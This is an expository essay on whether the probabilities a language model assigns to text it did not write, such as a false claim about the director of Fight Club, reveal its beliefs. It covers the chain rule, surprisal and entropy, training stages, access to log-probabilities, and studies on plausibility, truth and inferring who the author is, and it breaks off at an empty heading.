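# Inferring a language model's beliefs from the probabilities it assigns to text it did not write

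## What a language model computes when it reads a text

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of a text, it computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow. It does this the same way whether a person, another model, or the model itself wrote the text. Chat assistants use these probabilities to generate replies, and researchers also use them as evidence of what a model believes.

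Suppose a user types "The director of *Fight Club* was Sofia Coppola." (It was David Fincher.) A researcher finds that the model gave "Sofia" a probability of 0.002 after the first six words, and concludes that the model did not believe the sentence. This is a natural inference, and Google Cloud encourages a similar one, though about text that the model generates rather than text it only receives, like the user's sentence. It tells developers that such probabilities help with "understanding the model's confidence in its predictions", and that a low one can be a sign of factual error.

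In the usual philosophical sense, to believe something is to take a proposition to be true, where a proposition is what a sentence claims, however it is worded. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, note that philosophers normally treat credences as real mental states that, together with what a person values, cause behaviour. The 0.002 appears to be an estimate of how likely one string of characters is to come after another, not a credence. Inferring a credence about who directed a film from that estimate requires an argument that starts from what the model computes.

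### Tokens and the chain rule

A model works on tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Developers fix the vocabulary before training and give each token a numerical ID. Keeling and Street describe the computation that follows. The network turns each ID into a vector, a list of numbers, and tokens with similar uses have similar vectors. A stack of layers then revises every vector using the others, so that the vector for "Club" reflects the "Fight" before it. A final layer converts the result into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and a normalising step turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, called the next-token distribution. In an example from Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the model might give its highest probability to "be" after "To be or not to".

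Next-token probabilities combine into the probability of a whole text by the chain rule, which Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, write as

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. (Wagner and Abend mention one pathological exception, a model that gives some probability to texts that never end.) The same rule scores part of a text given the rest. Suppose "Sofia" and "Coppola" are single tokens, with a probability of 0.002 for "Sofia" and 0.95 for "Coppola" once "Sofia" has appeared. The two names together then have a probability of 0.002 × 0.95 = 0.0019, given the first six words. The second name completes the false claim, but its probability is close to 1. A low probability belongs to a particular place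 in the text, here the place where the director's name first becomes guessable, and the claim as a whole has no separate probability.

The product of the probabilities shrinks quickly as a text gets longer. In an example from Keeling and Street, fifty words with a probability of 0.8 each have a combined probability of about 0.000014, and the figures for longer texts soon become too small for a computer to store. Software therefore adds the logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities or "logprobs", instead of multiplying the probabilities.

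### Scoring a text and generating one

Scoring a finished text takes one pass through the network, which computes a probability distribution over the next token at every position at once. Each distribution depends only on the tokens up to that point, so it is the same as if the text had stopped there. The software then looks up the probability of the token that actually came next at each position. The model doesn't generate a reply during this procedure, and no step checks whether the text is true.

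Generating text uses the same distributions. In Keeling and Street's example, the prompt is "Who directed Fight Club?" The software draws a token at random from the distribution at the end of the prompt, according to its probabilities, and perhaps gets "David". It appends "David" to the prompt, runs the network again, draws "Fincher", and continues in this way. Scoring differs only in taking each next token from the existing text instead of drawing it. Scoring a generated text therefore recovers the probabilities the software used to draw its tokens.

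Software often reshapes the distribution before drawing a token from it, usually with a setting called temperature. Temperatures below 1 favour tokens that were already likely, so the resulting text is more predictable than the model's unaltered distribution implies. Comparisons between a model's own output and other people's text need to hold this setting fixed or correct for it.

### Who can take the measurement

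Anyone who can run a model's weights can get all the probabilities it computes for a text. vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), returns log-probabilities for the entire vocabulary on request and has a separate setting, `prompt_logprobs`, for supplied tokens. One use of this setting, according to an answer on the program's forum (*What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?*), is scoring the options of a multiple-choice question without generating anything. Some companies that host open-weight models also provide log-probabilities for supplied tokens over the internet. Fireworks AI's *Create Completion* describes options that return the prompt, or only its last few tokens, with log-probabilities, and Weights & Biases lists a `prompt_logprobs` parameter.

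Log-probabilities for text the model did not write are harder to get from large closed models. According to *Chat*, the reference for OpenAI's chat interface, the response includes log-probabilities for the message the model generates but not for the messages it receives. A generated token gets its true value only if it was among the 20 most likely; otherwise, the interface returns a placeholder of −9999. With the newest models, developers can request log-probabilities only if they switch reasoning off, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, and reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

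An older OpenAI interface had the options needed to get a model's probabilities for a supplied text. OpenAI's *Create completion* describes one option that repeats the prompt in the response and another that attaches log-probabilities, but it names only three models, all old. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for all three, and by November OpenAI had removed them from its list of upcoming shutdowns.

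Other developers also restrict access to log-probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* layer lets programs written for OpenAI's models call Claude, but it ignores requests for log-probabilities and returns the field empty. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* why log-probabilities had disappeared after Gemini 2.5. A respondent answered that Gemini 3 models no longer return them, by design.

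Outside researchers cannot currently check how the most capable closed models scored a user's sentence, and the published evidence comes mostly from open-weight models. Even *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026), a study of how models treat their own text, reports measurements on Llama, Qwen, Gemma and other models with public weights, although Lindsey works at Anthropic. How far such results apply to closed models is an open question.

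### Surprisal, entropy and cross-entropy

The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, $-\ln p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 nats, one with probability 0.5 has 0.69, and "Sofia", with probability 0.002, has 6.2. Surprisal is a technical term and implies nothing about whether anything in the model resembles surprise.

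Entropy is the average surprisal that the model expects at a position before any token has appeared there:

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v) \ln p(v)$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Entropy is low when one continuation has most of the probability and high when the probability is spread over many. It depends only on the predicted distribution, whereas surprisal also depends on which token came next.

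The researcher who found that "Sofia" had a probability of 0.002 also needs to know how the model distributed the rest of the probability. If the model spread its probability evenly over 500 tokens, each would get 0.002, the entropy would be 6.2 nats, and "Sofia" would be as likely as every alternative. If "David" had 0.95 and 25 other tokens, including "Sofia", shared the rest equally, "Sofia" would still get 0.002, but the entropy would be only 0.36 nats. The low probability could suggest disagreement with the text only in the second case, where another name was more likely. Readers cannot distinguish the two cases if a report gives only the probability of the supplied word.

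Both quantities so far concern a single prediction. To describe how a model fares on a whole body of text, one needs a second distribution $q$, the one from which the text comes. Cross-entropy is the average surprisal under the model's distribution $p$ when the tokens follow $q$:

$$H(q,p) = -\sum_v q(v) \ln p(v) = H(q) + KL(q \,\|\, p)$$

The expected surprisal is the sum of two parts. The first is the entropy of the source, $H(q)$, which is the expected surprisal of a perfect predictor. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_v q(v) \ln \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$, which is the average extra surprisal from predicting with $p$ when the text follows $q$. It is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are the same.

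For example, the next token in a text might be either "tea" or "coffee". The model gives them probabilities $p = (0.9, 0.1)$, but the people who write such texts use each half the time, so $q = (0.5, 0.5)$.

| Quantity | Calculation | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the model, $H(p)$ | −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Entropy of the source, $H(q)$ | −0.5 ln 0.5 − 0.5 ln 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Divergence, $KL(q \,\|\, p)$ | 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) | 0.511 |
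| Cross-entropy, $H(q,p)$ | −0.5 ln 0.9 − 0.5 ln 0.1 | 1.204 |

The last figure is the sum of the two above it. If the model wrote the word by sampling from its own distribution, its average surprisal would be 0.325 nats. Its average surprisal is 1.204 nats on the words the human writers chose. More than half of this, 0.693 nats, is not due to any error in the model, because a coin flip between two words is hard for anyone to predict.

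In practice nobody knows $q$ for human writing. Researchers estimate the cross-entropy by averaging the model's surprisal over many tokens, which gives the sum but not its two parts. A high average may mean that the model's expectations are wrong or that the source is varied. Nor does a low average mean that the model's distribution matches the writers'. If the writers always chose "tea", the model's average surprisal would be 0.105 nats, less than the 0.325 nats it would get on its own output.

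Many papers report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average surprisal. A perplexity of $N$ means the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among $N$ equally likely options. The cross-entropy of 1.204 corresponds to a perplexity of 3.3, worse than the 2 of a model whose probabilities matched the writers' habits. The perplexity exceeds the number of available words because the model gave a confident prediction with the wrong proportions.

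### What training does to these numbers

Developers train a model in stages that treat supplied text differently. In the first stage, pretraining, they run the network over a vast body of human text and adjust its parameters to lower the surprisal of each next token. This is the same as lowering the cross-entropy between the text and the model and, since the entropy of the source is fixed, the same as lowering the divergence. Wagner and Abend therefore describe pretraining as an estimate of the distribution that generated the data. Every token counts in training, regardless of who wrote it or whether its sentence is true. The result is a base model, which continues texts plausibly but follows instructions unreliably.

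Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to respond in conversation. Developers collect requests paired with good responses and again train the model to lower its surprisal, but usually only on the tokens of the response. The model conditions on the request without being trained to predict it.

Further training then works on whole responses. In one common form, developers train a second network, a reward model, on human judgements of the language model's answers, then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. Wagner and Abend point out that this objective alone would put all the probability on the single best-scoring response, so developers add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier distribution. Other forms reward results that a program can check, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. OLMo-3, one of the models that Asvin G. and Lindsey studied,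 went through supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

Post-training therefore seldom teaches a model directly how users write. The model's predictions over a user's message come mostly from pretraining on human text of every sort, though training on responses can also shift them, because all predictions share one set of parameters. The argument rests on which tokens developers count, so it doesn't establish how large that shift is. Still, it gives a reason to read the 0.002 for "Sofia" first as a forecast of what people write after those six words. Wagner and Abend go further and argue that the different training stages and uses give a model's probabilities three distinct possible meanings.

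None of this shows that a model only predicts tokens. Millière and Buckner call that inference the "redescription fallacy". It mistakes the objective a system was trained on for a full account of what the system does, and it overlooks any training that follows training on prediction. A network could have acquired something like beliefs because they help it predict text. Even then, its next-token probabilities might not reveal them.

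### Kinds of supplied text

Supplied text is everything in a model's context that the model did not generate there. OpenAI's chat interface labels each message as developer, system, user, assistant or tool. Developer and system messages contain standing instructions from whoever built the application. User messages contain what a person typed and anything they pasted in, such as a news article or another model's answer. Tool messages contain the results of programs the model called, such as the text of a web page. The labels record where a passage sits in the conversation, which is only a rough guide to who wrote it.

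Supplied text can also include a model's own earlier writing. If a user copies yesterday's answer into today's question, that answer is part of the user's turn, and the model did not generate it in the current exchange.

Prefill is text placed in the model's turn that the model did not write, so it falls between supplied text and the model's own output. Developers send a conversation as a list of messages, and they can usually write the earlier assistant messages themselves. Some interfaces also let them write the start of a reply for the model to finish, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can do both. The model continues from the prefilled words as if it had generated them. Training includes a similar situation, since the responses used in supervised fine-tuning typically come from people or other models. Prefill is useful to researchers because it lets them change the author of a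 passage while keeping its position fixed. Asvin G. and Lindsey placed one model's answers in another model's turn and found that post-trained models predict with lower entropy when the words in that turn are their own.

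## How likely a sentence is and how likely it is to be true

Pretraining adjusts a model to lower its average surprisal on human text, and this objective determines what the resulting probabilities estimate. Suppose "tea" follows a certain phrase in 70% of the documents that contain the phrase, and "coffee" in the other 30%. A model that gives "tea" a probability of $p$, and "coffee" the rest, has an expected surprisal of

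$$L(p) = -0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln(1-p)$$

The slope is zero only at $p = 0.7$, where $0.7/p = 0.3/(1-p)$. The expected surprisal there is 0.61 nats. At $p = 0.9$ it is 0.76, and at $p = 1$ it is infinite, because "coffee" sometimes appears even though the model gives it probability zero. With more than two tokens, expected surprisal is still lowest only when the model's distribution matches the source's, because only then is the divergence zero. Statisticians call such a loss strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster minimises its expected value only by giving the true probabilities.

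Pretraining loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often each continuation appears in text. If one in 500 of the documents containing "The director of *Fight Club* was" continued with "Sofia", the loss would be lowest when the model gave "Sofia" a probability of 0.002, whether those writers were mistaken, joking or making up examples for a test. Who actually directed the film affects the loss only by affecting what people write.

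Real models fall short of this ideal, especially on unfamiliar text. *What does a language model model?*, a blog post about the raw scores behind the probabilities, notes that training a model to predict the next token does not teach it how likely its input is. The post adds that the loss barely constrains the raw scores on bizarre inputs. The probabilities for an odd sentence therefore depend on how the network generalises from other text.

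### Text, answers and events

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, distinguish three distributions that a model's output might be meant to match. Their example is a biased coin, such as one that lands heads 70% of the time.

| Target | What it describes | Ideal probability of "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Source distribution | What people write next in texts like this one | The share of such texts that continue with "heads" |
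| Response prediction | The answer with the best expected score | 1 |
| Event distribution | How often the coin lands heads | 0.7 |

The 1 in the middle row is correct for its purpose. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, always guessing heads is right 70% of the time, while guessing heads at random on 70% of tosses is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The value in the top row could be almost anything. Wagner and Abend cite evidence that models lean towards "heads" even when the prompt describes the coin as fair, and they treat this as a bias in the text.

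The relevant target for a sentence in a user's message is the source distribution, because the model is predicting words that someone else wrote. Training on responses and rewards moves a model's answers towards the middle row, which a later section covers.

Text and events can come apart even when every writer is honest and well informed. Wagner and Abend mention a finding by Paik and colleagues (2021) that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green. The likely reason is that people seldom mention the colour of a yellow banana. Researchers call this tendency to leave out the obvious reporting bias. It is easy to express as a formula. If $r(y)$ is the rate at which people who encounter an outcome $y$ write it down, then

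$$P_{\text{text}}(y) \propto P_{\text{event}}(y) \times r(y)$$

Suppose that 95 of every 100 bananas are yellow and five are green, and that writers mention the colour of 2% of the yellow ones and 60% of the green ones. That makes 1.9 mentions of yellow for every 3 mentions of green. Where the text mentions a banana's colour, an ideal predictor would give "green" a probability of 0.61, although only 5% of bananas are green. That probability would be correct for the text and would not reflect a mistake about bananas.

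### When the two distributions would coincide

Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants event probabilities should have the model state them in its output, for example by writing "heads, 70%". They call this second-order prediction. If a coin has a 70% chance of heads, a model that aims for accuracy has to answer "heads" when asked how the coin will land, so its answer includes the probability only if the question asks for it. *Position*, in its abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), calls second-order prediction "the only theoretically sound method", but the full paper makes an exception for a separate estimator trained to produce probabilities.

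Whether the word "only" is justified depends on what would have to hold of the training text for token probabilities to do the same job. The paper's analysis, together with the formula above, implies these conditions:

- Writers know the outcome and report it accurately.
- They are equally likely to report every outcome, so $r(y)$ is constant.
- Each outcome has a single wording, or the researcher can add up the probabilities of all its wordings. ("Heads" competes for probability with "The coin landed on heads".)
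- If writers are guessing, their estimates are correct and they guess in proportion to them. Someone who always names the likeliest outcome fails this condition.

Some text comes close. In a complete log of the coin's tosses, 70% of the entries would be "heads", so an ideal predictor would give "heads" a probability of 0.7 as the next entry without stating any percentage. Wagner and Abend allow for such cases as toy settings. A researcher who knew $r(y)$ could also correct for it, but nobody knows these rates for ordinary prose. So "only" is too strong as a claim about every possible text, though it is reasonable for writing about films, health or politics.

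The probabilities a model states can also be wrong. "70%" is itself made of tokens, and a base model that continues "The chance of heads is" predicts what a writer would put there. Wagner and Abend acknowledge that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% probability do not happen 70% of the time. They argue that this is a fault in the model's knowledge or reasoning, which further training can reduce, whereas removing the bias from token probabilities would require different training data or a different loss. Their argument is therefore about which quantity to aim for, and it leaves open how accurate stated probabilities are now.

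How much evidence a sentence's probability gives about its truth remains an open question. If people write true sentences more often than false ones, being true should raise a sentence's probability on average, even if that probability is not the probability that the sentence is true. Experiments can measure this effect if they separate it from everything else that affects the sentence's probability.

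### What else affects a sentence's probability

Longer sentences tend to be less probable, whatever they say. Rare words also lower a sentence's probability. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "He went to the store", which is more probable than "Cordelia went to the store" even though the two are equally grammatical.

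The probability a language model assigns to a sentence depends on its wording, even when the meaning barely changes. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) compared pairs of sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer". People's plausibility ratings for the two versions had a correlation of 0.90, while the scores from the five models tested had correlations between 0.27 and 0.56. The models' scores were more consistent when a sentence changed from active to passive voice, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.93, compared with 0.96 for people.

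Kauf and colleagues also swapped the participants in an event, so that "The teacher bought the laptop" became "The laptop bought the teacher". This kept the words almost the same but made the event much less plausible. The models' scores for the two versions were still strongly correlated, from 0.57 to 0.95 depending on the model and the kind of sentence. People's ratings of the two versions were not positively correlated. So a sentence's score depended far more on which words it contained than on whether the event made sense. Many implausible sentences with common words scored higher than plausible sentences with rare ones.

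The probability a model assigns to a single sentence it did not write is hard to interpret, because a low value could come from an odd claim or from odd vocabulary.

### Minimal pairs

The standard control is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ by one word or another small detail, so length, style and most of the vocabulary are the same in both. The researcher checks only which sentence the model assigns the higher probability.

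Hu and colleagues give a formal argument for this practice in the study of grammar. They treat the probability of a sentence as the product of a message that someone wants to express and a process that usually, but not always, expresses it grammatically. Let $m$ be the message, $s$ the grammatical sentence that expresses it, $s'$ a version with one error, and $\epsilon$ the small probability of making an error. Under their assumptions,

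$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m)$$

$$\log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + \log \epsilon + \log A$$

where $A$ collects terms that they treat as constant. Subtracting one line from the other removes $\log P(m)$, the probability of the message. Only the cost of the error remains. If the two sentences express different messages, nothing cancels, and a common message can outweigh a grammatical error. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people write about one moon far more often than several.

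Hu and colleagues tested their predictions on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. On the English sets, GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs. The researchers then pooled all the sentences and measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC never exceeded 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency. Critics had cited such poor separation as proof that string probability cannot measure grammatical knowledge. Hu and colleagues show that it is expected when the sentences convey different messages, however well the model has learned grammar.

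The argument does not carry over to truth, because a true sentence and a false one cannot share a message the way a grammatical sentence and its ungrammatical counterpart can. "The director of *Fight Club* was David Fincher" and the same sentence with Sofia Coppola express different messages, so $\log P(m)$ stays in the comparison. It is most of what the comparison measures, and $P(m)$ is the probability that someone expresses the message, not the probability that the message is true. A minimal pair of claims controls for length and shared wording, but not for reporting bias, how famous the two names are, or how often people repeat a particular mistake.

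### Plausible and implausible events

Plausibility was the first test of whether these comparisons reflect facts about the world in addition to grammar. Kauf and colleagues scored 1,215 minimal pairs with five models released between 2018 and 2023, none of them trained to follow instructions. A model got a pair right if it gave the plausible sentence the higher score, so guessing would be right half the time. The main results for active sentences, with people's ratings scored the same way, were as follows.

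| Implausible sentence | Pairs | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible ("The laptop bought the teacher") | 128 | 1.00 | 0.93–0.98 |
| Atypical ("The actor won the battle") | 395 | 0.99 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Roles reversed ("The criminal is arresting the cop") | 38 | 1.00 | 0.79–0.89 |
| Unlikely ("The boy tutored the nanny") | 129 | 0.95 | 0.74–0.84 |

The models did almost as well as people on impossible events and clearly worse on unlikely ones. Kauf and colleagues suggest reporting bias as one explanation. Text overrepresents newsworthy events, so models assign higher probabilities to descriptions of them, while impossible events hardly appear. They also point out that the impossible sentences broke a rule of word use, since "bought" normally needs a living subject. A model could learn that rule without learning much about purchases.

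Models' high scores at telling possible events from impossible ones also depended on how the sentence pairs were designed. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) varied possibility, typicality and relatedness to the context separately. Under some conditions, every model they tested, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo, did worse than chance. The models gave a higher probability to "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" than to the same sentence ending in "the explorer". Only the second is possible, but "brake" is more closely related to "car". The earlier pairs, which swapped the teacher and the laptop, had the same nouns in both sentences, so relatedness could not mislead the models in this way.

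*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) compared log-probabilities with direct questions on base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models. Log-probabilities gave accuracies of 0.93 to 0.97 on the impossible events and 0.71 to 0.82 on the unlikely ones. Direct questions gave erratic results. When asked which of two sentences was more plausible, the tuned version of Mistral reached 0.84 on the unlikely events, compared with 0.73 from its log-probabilities, but Falcon and MPT performed at chance on every prompt. These are small models from 2023, and direct questions may work better on the much stronger models that now exist. More important here, instruction tuning lowered Mistral's log-probability accuracy on unlikely events from 0.82 to 0.73, which means that the same measurement can carry less information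 in a chat assistant.

Their second experiment shows that the effect of context is clearer at the word that makes a sentence odd than over the whole sentence. "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" is odd on its own but makes sense if the girl has dressed up as a canary. The researchers compared the sentence's probability after that explanation with its probability after an irrelevant remark about a cute child. At the word "beak", the probability was higher after the explanation in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Over the whole sentence, it was higher in 76% to 84% of cases. The later words dilute the difference because, once "beak" has appeared, a yellow tail is easy to predict whatever came before, just as "Coppola" is after "Sofia".

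### True and false claims

A plausible sentence can still be false, as "Sofia Coppola directed *Fight Club*" is. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested the inference more directly, using 48,680 short true and false statements on six topics in eight languages. The study scored the statements with base and instruction-tuned versions of 12 Qwen and Gemma models with up to 14 billion parameters.

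They compared the plain log-probability of a claim with several alternatives. One asks the model whether the claim is true and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the reply. Another scores the claim twice, once after words that introduce a factual statement ($z_1$) and once after words that introduce a non-factual one ($z_0$), and takes the difference:

$$E(y) = \log q(y \mid z_1) - \log q(y \mid z_0)$$

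This reverses the minimal pair by keeping the claim $y$ the same and changing the introduction. A rare name or clumsy phrase in the claim therefore lowers both terms, and its effect largely cancels. The table gives the AUC for each method, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one.

| Score | English | German | Hindi | Mean of 8 languages |
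|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the claim | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| "True" against "False" as a reply | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Factual against non-factual introduction | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

Plain log-probability carries some evidence about truth in English, but a false claim scores higher than a true one more than a quarter of the time. In Hindi it is barely better than chance, even though the statements are translations of the English ones. The contrast helps in English, which suggests that wording was hiding some of the evidence, but no method comes close to being reliable. The AUC for the contrast fell from 0.74 in base models without chat formatting to 0.65 in instruction-tuned models with it, so the evidence was again weaker in the setting where people use assistants.

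Srey and colleagues also converted the contrast into a probability that the claim is true. That step requires an assumption about what share of the claims are false, because the ranking of the claims contains no information about it. They assumed half. When they changed the actual share to 10% or 90% without adjusting the assumption, the average error in the stated confidence rose from about 0.1 to as much as 0.4.

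### Why truth affects likelihood at all

The training loss has no term for truth, so any advantage for true claims must come from patterns in the text. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) looked for such patterns by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one, so frequency alone gave neither version an advantage.

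When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a higher probability per token than the incorrect one in 87.4% of pairs. Krestnikov shows that most of this preference arises because each pair includes only one error. If an error can take many forms, each form gets only a small share of the probability, so the correct solution easily outscores any one of them. When he compared the correct solution with every error that could have occurred, its share was 59.0%, while a model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

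Comparing a true claim with one false alternative at a time doesn't show how much probability a model gives to false claims in total. A model might give "David" a probability of 0.3 as the first name of the director of *Fight Club* and spread the other 0.7 evenly over 100 wrong names. "David" would then be more than 40 times as probable as any one wrong name, although the model gave most of its probability to wrong names.

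The advantage disappeared when the errors followed a single consistent rule. In the main experiment, the correct solutions got 48.8% of the probability at the same model size, and Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall to the length of the solutions. Models with up to 3 billion parameters gave similar results, though one differently constructed rule left the correct answer slightly ahead. When consistent errors made up 60% of the solutions, the model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs, and when they made up 80%, it did so in 90%. These are small models trained on artificial text, so the percentages do not transfer to commercial systems, but the mechanism probably does, because a popular misconception is more like a consistent rule than a random slip. A model may give a false claim a low probability only because people who get the matter wrong do so in many different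 ways.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) proposes that false statements tend to occur in the same documents. Its evidence comes from news articles in which annotators marked whether each event mentioned certainly happened or certainly did not. About 2.1% of the mentions were of events that did not happen. The chance that two mentions from the same article were both of this kind was 0.0009, twice what it would be if they were scattered at random. This evidence is indirect, because an accurate article can mention an event to deny it. If false assertions do cluster in the same way, a model can lower its loss by tracking how truthful a document has been so far. An ideal predictor would then give a false sentence a higher probability when the document already contains another one, even though the facts are the same.

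## Whose belief a prediction about text expresses

If false statements cluster in documents, one likely reason is that people who write one false statement tend to write others. Someone who has just written that vaccines contain microchips is more likely than most people to write that the Moon landing was faked. A network therefore predicts human text better if it picks up signs of who is writing. It may then give a false sentence a high probability because it has correctly identified a mistaken author.

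### Averaging over possible authors

An ideal predictor that is unsure who is writing averages over the possibilities:

$$p(\text{text} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{\text{authors}} p(\text{author} \mid \text{context}) \; p(\text{text} \mid \text{author}, \text{context})$$

The first factor is the probability that a given author wrote the context, and the second is the probability that this author would continue with the text in question. An "author" here is whatever produced the text, including a newspaper or a piece of software. The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it doesn't imply that a network computes the two factors separately.

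Suppose a conspiracy writer continues "The Moon landing was" with "faked" half the time, and every other writer does so 1% of the time. If the context makes it 80% likely that the conspiracy writer is writing, "faked" has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.402. If the context makes it only 5% likely, the probability is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0345.

| Chance of the conspiracy writer | Probability of "faked" | Surprisal (nats) | Chance of the conspiracy writer after "faked" |
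|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.402 | 0.91 | 99.5% |
| 5% | 0.0345 | 3.37 | 72% |

The word is almost 12 times as likely in the top row. The predictor has the same information about the Moon in both rows, and only its information about the writer differs.

The last column matters when a message contains several claims. Suppose the next sentence could make another false claim, which the conspiracy writer also makes half the time and other writers make 1% of the time. In the bottom row, this second claim would have a probability of 0.0345 without the word "faked" and 0.37 after it, provided that each kind of writer makes the two claims independently. A researcher who took these numbers for credences would conclude that the predictor had become much more inclined to believe false claims within one sentence.

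### Language models as models of authors

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) based an account of language models on this kind of inference. He started with an imaginary encyclopedia in which a third of the authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and a third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article had one author and did not state that author's type. He trained a small network on 10,000 such articles, each ten propositions long.

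The articles the network generated were mostly consistent with individual authors. Of these articles, 31% fitted the first type and 33% the second, while the other 36% fitted only the authors who believed everything. A simple classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author's type 98% of the time. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first type, 89% of the propositions the network generated were ones that type believed. The network had learned to infer the author's type and use it in its predictions, although it was trained only to predict the next token.

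For real text, Andreas describes an author as having beliefs $B$ about the world and desires $D$ about how it should be. These lead to an intention $I$ to communicate something, and the intention leads to an utterance $U$. In his account, a language model is a smoothed version of the distribution that results when many such people write:

$$p(U) = \sum_{B,D,I} p(B,D) \; p(I \mid B,D) \; p(U \mid I)$$

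This is the same average over authors, with each author's state of mind made explicit. The context narrows the average because, as Andreas writes, it constrains the "beliefs, desires, and intentions of a hypothetical author". In his example, a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". A good continuation depends on what else a person who thinks rutabagas are sentient would believe, even though that belief is false and rare in the training data.

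A writer's desires and intentions make it harder to infer their beliefs from text. A person might write that the Moon landing was faked because they believe it, to mock those who do, or as dialogue in a novel. A model could assign the sentence a high probability in any of these cases, so the probability may not even show what the predicted author believes. Andreas adds that his account is a simplification, because some text has no communicative intention behind it.

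One of his examples shows a model distinguishing a person's belief from the facts. He gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the model had Pat predict that they would fall at the same rate. When the story described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict, as such a person well might, that the ball would land first, then added that this was incorrect because the chamber contained no air.

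Andreas concludes that we should not expect a language model as a whole to encode a belief about any proposition, because such beliefs exist only for the individual agents it models in context. This is right about his encyclopedia, where true and false propositions differ only in who accepts them. It is less clearly right about ordinary text, because real authors write about the same world, and a network that encodes how things are can use this to predict every well-informed author. Such an encoding might count as a belief of the whole network, but the probability of a single sentence would still depend on both that belief and a guess about who is writing.

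### Simulating a character or predicting many

On one well-known view, a language model is a simulator. The pseudonymous writer janus proposed the idea in 2022, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues developed a related account of role play in 2023. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026) summarise the view in *Where is the Mind?*, a pretrained model is an engine that can generate a vast range of characters to suit the context. It might generate a physician on one prompt and a conspiracy theorist on another. These characters may have views about the Moon even if the engine has none.

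*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* objects that a base model predicts a distribution over everything that could have produced the text, rather than running one character. Its example is a news story that opens with Senator John McCain being seen bartending at a seedy nightclub. From a few quick samples, the post's author estimated that an OpenAI model assigned about a 90% probability to the story having come from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. The model presumably could not identify the writer or the publication date, so its prediction has to cover all the possibilities. A defender of the simulator view replied that a simulation was always meant as a distribution over possible worlds, which narrows as the prompt supplies more information. The post's author agreed that this was the correct reading of janus but thought most people used the word differently.

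The dispute is partly about terminology, but it affects how to interpret the probabilities. In the invented example, one writer would use "faked" half the time and the others 1% of the time. The 3.45% figure is an average over writers who disagree, and none of them would use the word at that rate, so it can't be the credence of any character the model might be simulating. The average approaches a single author's habits only when the context leaves little doubt about who is writing, which it rarely does at the start of a user's first message.

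### What would hold the belief

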